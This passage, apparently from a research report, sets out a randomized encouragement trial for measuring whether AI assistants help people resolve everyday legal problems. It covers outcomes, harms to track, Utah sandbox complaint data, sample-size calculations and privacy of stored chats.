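A population study would start with people who have a problem, offer an assistant to a random half of them, and ask everyone over the next year what happened. Following up a company's users shows how their problems ended, but it leaves out people who never opened a chat and doesn't show how the users' problems would have ended without the assistant.

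The design below is for everyday legal problems, such as the tenant's £400. The screening questions and most of the outcomes come from the OECD's model questionnaire, and the random offer follows the legal aid trials. Several precautions come from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience of AI trials. Regulators in Utah defined three of the harms. The eligibility rules, the interview dates, the rest of the harm list and the combination of parts are new and untested.

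### Recruiting people whose problems are still open

Interviewers read the list of everyday problems to a random sample of adults, without calling the problems legal. People can join if they have a problem that began in the past two years, is still open and rates at least 3 out of 10 for seriousness. If they have several, a computer picks one at random before the draw that decides who gets the assistant. If people chose the problem themselves after the draw, those with an assistant might pick one it had helped with.

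The first interview records how serious the problem is, when it began, what the person wants and what evidence they have, because people tend to forget or reinterpret these facts once they know the result. The tenant would say that they moved out on 4 April, that the landlord is keeping £400 and that they have dated photographs. If the deposit is in an insured scheme, the researchers then know that the deadline is 3 July, whatever the tenant later believes.

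Researchers also ask in this interview for permission to look up people's court and complaint records. If they asked after the draw, people who had just received free access might be more willing to agree, and the two groups with available records would no longer be similar.

### Encouraging people to use an assistant

In an encouragement design, everyone is free to use whatever they like, but a random half is encouraged to use the product. Here, that half would get a year's free access to a paid assistant, a ten-minute guide to describing a problem, and text reminders after a week and a month. The comparison group would get a leaflet with the same facts about deadlines and free dispute services as the invitation, so that both groups learn that help exists.

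The study would then measure what an assistant adds to a good leaflet. A charity that has no leaflet may want to know the assistant's effect compared with giving people nothing, which would require a third group and 50% more interviews.

Free access to a paid assistant makes the use effect harder to estimate. In the earlier example, 100 of every 1,000 people would have used an assistant anyway, and the calculation assumed that the offer changed nothing for them. But some of them might switch from a free chatbot to the paid one. If that resolved 6 more of their problems, the offer would produce 36 extra resolutions per 1,000 people instead of 30. Dividing by the 300 people whom the offer persuaded would give an estimated use effect of 12 percentage points instead of 10. The offer effect doesn't depend on this assumption, so it should be the main result.

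### Interviews and records

Interviewers contact everyone 1, 6 and 12 months after they join. At one month, people still remember which sources they used and what they did. The six-month interview measures the main outcomes, and the last one covers problems that take longer to resolve and whether earlier solutions have lasted. Everyone has the same follow-up period, which avoids right-censoring.

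The interviews may change what people do. A tenant asked in May whether they have started a dispute may then remember to start one. Both groups get this reminder, so it could hide a benefit if the assistant helps mainly by prompting people to act. Researchers could skip the one-month interview for a random quarter of each group and check whether offering the assistant has a larger effect at six months among the people who weren't interviewed.

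Court and complaint records cover people who stop answering surveys, and they don't depend on memory. But few problems reach a formal decision. At the rates in the UK government's 2023 survey, about 84 people in a group of 4,360 would have a decision on file (64% had a problem that had concluded, and 3% of those had a decision). That is too few to compare the two groups but enough to check whether people describe their results accurately.

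### Outcomes to choose before the start

Researchers should publish their outcomes before the draw, because anyone who measures a dozen things can find one that favours the assistant.

| Outcome | What the study records | Why the other outcomes would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Over | Whether the problem is resolved, abandoned or ongoing | A tenant can be owed money and still be waiting |
| Favourable | How much of what they wanted at the first interview people got | A problem can end with the tenant getting nothing |
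| Fair | What people think of the result and, separately, of the process | A tenant who damaged a wall may lose and think that right |
| Lasting | Whether a problem that was over at six months is still over at 12 | A landlord can agree to pay and then not do so |
| Money and time | Sums recovered, minus fees, travel and lost pay; hours spent | Winning £400 can cost £300 |
| Stress | The same short questionnaire at every interview | A dispute can end well after months of lost sleep |

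The main outcomes, both measured at six months, should be whether the problem is over and whether the result was favourable. If the study measured only the first, an assistant that persuaded everyone to give up would score well.

### Harms

People miss deadlines and drop good claims without AI too, so the study has to look for harms in both groups in the same way.

| Harm | How to find it |
|---|---|
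| Missed deadline | Work out the deadline from the first interview, then check when the person acted |
| Valid claim dropped | Have specialists rate each claim without knowing the person's group, and count the strong ones that people abandoned |
| Hopeless claim pursued | Use the same ratings to count weak claims that people took further, and what this cost them |
| Invented citation | Collect copies of letters and court papers, and look up the rules and cases in them |
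| Unnecessary purchase | Ask which services people paid for, and have specialists judge whether they needed them |
| Cost to others | Estimate the other side's bills, and delays to other people's cases |

Utah's experience shows why researchers should not rely on complaints to find these harms. In August 2020, the state's Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", which lets businesses try legal services that the rules would otherwise forbid, such as advice from people who aren't lawyers. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms that the scheme regulates: getting an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

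*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) assessed the scheme for IAALS, a legal research institute in Denver. By January 2024, businesses had delivered 76,216 services and clients had made 14 complaints. Nine complaints concerned one of the three harms, a rate of one per 8,468 services. The evaluation also includes the regulator's figure of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 in 76,216 is one in 5,444. Three audits of individual businesses found no substantial harm.

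The true rate of harm could be much higher, because clients complain only if they notice the harm, blame the service and know where to write. If one harmed client in ten complained, nine complaints would mean 90 harmed clients, or one per 850 services. If one in 100 complained, there would be 900, or one per 85. The second harm is especially hard for clients to notice, since people who don't know they had a right won't know to complain. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) reported only three complaints of this kind by September 2022.

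The complaint rate also looks lower because it is calculated per service rather than per client. By July 2023, about 24,000 clients had received 60,798 services, roughly 2.5 each. If that ratio held, nine complaints by January 2024 would be about one per 3,300 clients.

Asking people directly can give a very different result. In the Uswitch survey, nearly a quarter of people who had asked AI for advice reported a real problem from wrong guidance. The two rates are not comparable because the services and questions were different, but a method that relies on complaints will miss many problems.

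Utah's rate is also a poor guide to AI. Lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved delivered about four-fifths of the services. According to a draft report in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), no service with little or no lawyer involvement launched in the sandbox. Developers released chatbots to the public without asking the regulator for permission, so its complaint count would not normally include harm from them.

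Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers, so it is also unknown whether 1 in 8,468 is better or worse than they manage. The court accepted in 2023 that waiting for complaints was "too passive" and told businesses to survey their clients. But the regulator stopped publishing detailed monthly reports after January 2024 and now publishes fewer figures. The draft report says it is hard to learn much from missing data, and it advises other states to design their data collection from the start, with outside experts.

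A trial that asks everyone would avoid most of these problems, but it could still miss moderate harms. If 5% of the comparison group missed a deadline, a trial with 4,360 people per group could reliably detect an increase only if about 6.4% or more of the offer group missed one. If the offer raised AI use by 30 percentage points, that increase would mean nearly 5 extra missed deadlines for every 100 people it persuaded to use the assistant. Reviewing large numbers of chats is still the better way to find rarer errors.

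### How many people the study needs

The formula from the health trials gives the sample needed to detect the 3-point offer effect from the first section (52% against 49%) with 80% power at the 5% significance level:

People in each group = 7.85 × [(0.49 × 0.51) + (0.52 × 0.48)] ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360

In the JUSTICE survey, 43% of people had had a legal dispute in the past two years. If the same share of adults were eligible, researchers would have to screen about 10,100 people to fill each group of 4,360, or about 20,300 in total.

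However, many of those disputes would already be over, and an assistant cannot change how they ended. In the government's survey, 31% of problems were ongoing or too recent to say. At that rate, 13% of adults would have an open problem (0.43 × 0.31), and researchers would have to screen about 32,700 people per group. They may need to screen fewer, because many people have more than one problem and so are more likely to have one that is still open.

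Take-up matters even more, because a smaller gap in AI use between the groups shrinks the offer effect, and the required sample grows with the square of the shrinkage. If using an assistant raises the chance of resolution by 10 points, the numbers are:

| Use AI with the offer | Use AI without it | Offer effect | People needed per group | Adults to screen per group, if 43% are eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
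| 60% | 10% | 5 points | 1,570 | 3,700 |
| 40% | 10% | 3 points | 4,360 | 10,100 |
| 40% | 20% | 2 points | 9,810 | 22,800 |
| 40% | 30% | 1 point | 39,250 | 91,300 |

In the JUSTICE survey, 16% of people already used a chatbot for their disputes. If that share keeps rising, a study comparing AI with no AI may no longer be feasible in a few years. Researchers could then compare a better assistant with whatever people already use.

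A cheaper option is to include only people who say at screening that they would like help from an AI assistant. In the Uswitch survey, 39% of people said they would consider using AI instead of a solicitor. If the same share said yes at screening, and the offer raised use among them by 50 percentage points, researchers would need 1,570 people per group. They would screen about 9,400 per group (1,570 ÷ 0.43 ÷ 0.39), slightly fewer than before, and do about a third as many interviews. The result would apply only to people who wanted AI help. The screening question might also prompt some of the comparison group to use a chatbot, much as some claimants whom the Harvard office turned away found a representative elsewhere.

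If 20% of people stop answering by six months, a study must recruit 5,450 people per group to get 4,360 complete answers per group. Testing two main outcomes also increases the risk of a false positive. Splitting the 5% risk equally between the outcomes keeps the overall risk to at most 5%, but raises the number of complete answers needed per group from 4,360 to about 5,280.

### What people who run AI trials have learned

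Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. A population study would be bigger than any of the 16 trials they discussed, which had a median of 110 participants and a maximum of nearly 5,000. Many of those trials were about biology or security, but most of the obstacles would also apply to a study of tenants.

The model can change during the trial. An interviewee planning a study found that the same model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, it is unclear what the trial is testing. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or at least to label each version. A fixed version suits a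 trial of a few weeks, but over a year it would fall behind the chatbots that everyone else uses. A population study should therefore let the assistant update, record which version each person had, and recruit both groups in the same weeks.

Another problem is that comparison groups use AI anyway. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial's comparison group usually can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suggested remedies include monitoring the comparison group, lending people restricted laptops, and removing people who break the rules. Some researchers also offer an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty.

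A population study should keep comparison-group members who used an assistant, because removing them would bring back selection bias. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 people in the comparison group used an assistant, and 70 of them resolved their problem. Without those 100 people, the group's resolution rate would be 420 out of 900, or 46.7%, and the offer would appear to add 5.3 percentage points instead of 3. An encouragement design doesn't forbid anyone from using an assistant, so researchers need only an honest answer about use. Interviewers should still tell people at every interview that using a chatbot is fine, and ask about chatbots in a separate question.

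People's skill with AI also varies and changes. One interviewee said that a complete novice might gain little from AI but succeed after six months of practice. The suggested remedies are to measure people's skill, give everyone some training, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Researchers can also randomize experienced and inexperienced users separately, so that the groups being compared have the same mix of experience. If participants are trained, the result depends on the training as well as the assistant, as with the coaching at Penda's clinics. A ten-minute guide is a reasonable compromise because any charity could send one.

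Participants also know whether they got the assistant, and those who expect it to help may report less stress for that reason alone. The specialists who rate claims do not have to know who had it, and participants' expectations cannot change a bank transfer or a court record. The study should therefore give more weight to the money participants recover than to the stress they report.

People may have moved on to newer models by the time a trial ends, and researchers can't repeat the trial with a newer model without recruiting new participants. They could instead recruit continuously, enrolling about 1,450 people each quarter for six quarters. Each quarter's estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which is too wide to be useful alone. Together, the estimates would show whether the effect was growing, but only if the change was large.

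Some interviewees suggested piloting a study with AI agents as participants. This could cheaply reveal confusing questions, but simulated patients in the Oxford-led trial did not accurately predict how well real people would do, so researchers shouldn't use such a pilot to set the sample size.

### Detecting effects on people who got no offer

Spreading a few thousand offers across a country would not noticeably slow any court or fill any ombudsman's inbox. To measure spillovers, researchers have to offer the assistant to a large share of the people in some areas and to nobody in others, choosing the areas at random. They can then compare people without an offer in both kinds of area. Suppose the results after six months are:

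| Areas | People with an offer | People without an offer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of residents offered the assistant | 52% resolved | 48% resolved | 50% |
| Nobody offered it | | 49% resolved | 49% |

A trial run only in the first set of areas would show a gain of 4 points (52 − 48). That figure combines a 3-point gain for people who got the offer with a 1-point loss for their neighbours, perhaps because adjudicators took longer. The population as a whole gained 1 point.

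Randomising areas requires more interviews, because neighbours share courts and landlords and so have similar results. The sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of people interviewed per area and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. If *ρ* is 0.01, interviewing 20 people in each area raises the sample from 4,360 to about 5,190 people per group, in 260 areas. Interviewing 100 in each would raise it to about 8,680. Detecting the 1-point harm to neighbours would take about 39,000 people per group even without this adjustment, which makes interviews too expensive. Researchers could instead look for delays in court and complaint records, which cover every case in an area.

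A phased rollout is a cheaper way to get a similar comparison. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that companies often release products in stages anyway, but researchers rarely take advantage of this. A housing charity with 200 local branches could give the assistant to 50 of them every six months, in random order. Branches that were still waiting would serve as the comparison, and every branch would eventually get the assistant. The interval matters because if the charity added 50 branches every month, the last ones would get the assistant after three months, before many disputes had ended. If the charity started with its keenest branches instead of choosing at random, selection bias would return.

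Changes in the law can also create comparisons, though weaker ones. In May 2026, Utah's working group heard that proposed New York legislation could shut down Depositron, an AI tool that helps tenants recover deposits. If it did, researchers could compare deposit disputes in New York and other states before and after the shutdown. But anything else that changed in New York at the same time could explain the difference.

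### When to run it

Development economists, who have long used trials to test anti-poverty programmes, have proposed evaluating AI products in a set order. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* describes four levels: whether the model gives the desired responses, whether people interact with the product in a useful way, whether it improves what they think, feel and do, and whether access to it improves their lives. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, convened 30 experts, who agreed on practices for each level and published them in an April 2026 playbook. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early.

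The advice makes sense for a new product. Following 8,720 people for a year is pointless if a few hundred test questions would reveal that the assistant gives the wrong deadline. But passing the first three levels doesn't mean that a product will pass the fourth. The weaker Kenyan businesses, for example, acted on their adviser's advice and lost money. An impact study of general chatbots also wouldn't be premature, since the public already uses them for legal problems.

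IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests a different order for products that keep changing. After checking that the product works, researchers run an impact evaluation to get a baseline. They then test changes by randomly assigning users to different versions, using quicker measures where necessary, and repeat the impact evaluation when enough has changed. This is the better plan for AI help because the first large study can also check the quick measures. For example, if the assistant led some people to file a dispute within one month, but filing did not make them more likely to get their money back by six months, developers should stop using disputes filed as a sign of success.

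Government teams face the same timing problem. *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, by a UK government team that builds AI tools, says that the team can't always pause development to evaluate a fixed version, and that it matches its rigour to the speed required. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments to consult evaluators as early as possible and to set aside resources when they plan delivery. Early planning makes it easy to arrange a random rollout, which is usually impossible after launch.

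### Cost, speed and privacy

Interviews would probably account for most of the cost. Suppose screening costs $1 per person on an online panel and each interview costs $25. With 5,450 recruits per group, four interviews each would cost about $1.09 million. Screening would add about $25,000 if 43% of adults were eligible and $82,000 if only 13% were, so requiring participants to have an open problem is worth the extra screening. Including only people who want AI help would cut the total to about $470,000. Screening a random sample of the whole population, including people who are not online, would cost much more.

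In the last part of their Utah evaluation, Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2026) put the cost of overseeing the sandbox at $1.3 million to $1.5 million over three years. They estimate that the sandbox produced $1.17 to $1.71 of social value per dollar. But parts of that estimate depend on assumptions about what clients would otherwise have done, which a trial would measure. For example, they assume that 80% to 82% of clients' problems would have gone ahead without a lawyer. Tracking complaints is also resource-intensive, according to an interim memo in the papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026).

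Recruitment would take four months, follow-up six and analysis two, so the main results would be ready after a year. The 12-month interviews would take at least another six months. Researchers could publish data on what people had done within the first month much sooner, but they should not present those data as evidence of benefit.

Privacy limits how much the study can learn from people's chats. Only a third of the chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey shared their chats. Researchers should therefore let people join without sharing them, and analyse the chats as a separate part of the study.

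Stored chats could also hurt participants. The draft report for Utah's working group cites a federal ruling in New York that conversations with Claude have no lawyer-client protection, because Claude isn't a lawyer. A federal court in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff hand over material from using ChatGPT, on the grounds that it reflected the plaintiff's own thinking. The law is unsettled, so a landlord's lawyer might ask for a tenant's chats, including one that mentions a hole in the wall. Researchers should warn people of this risk before they join, store names separately from answers, and delete the text of each chat once they have recorded what they need.
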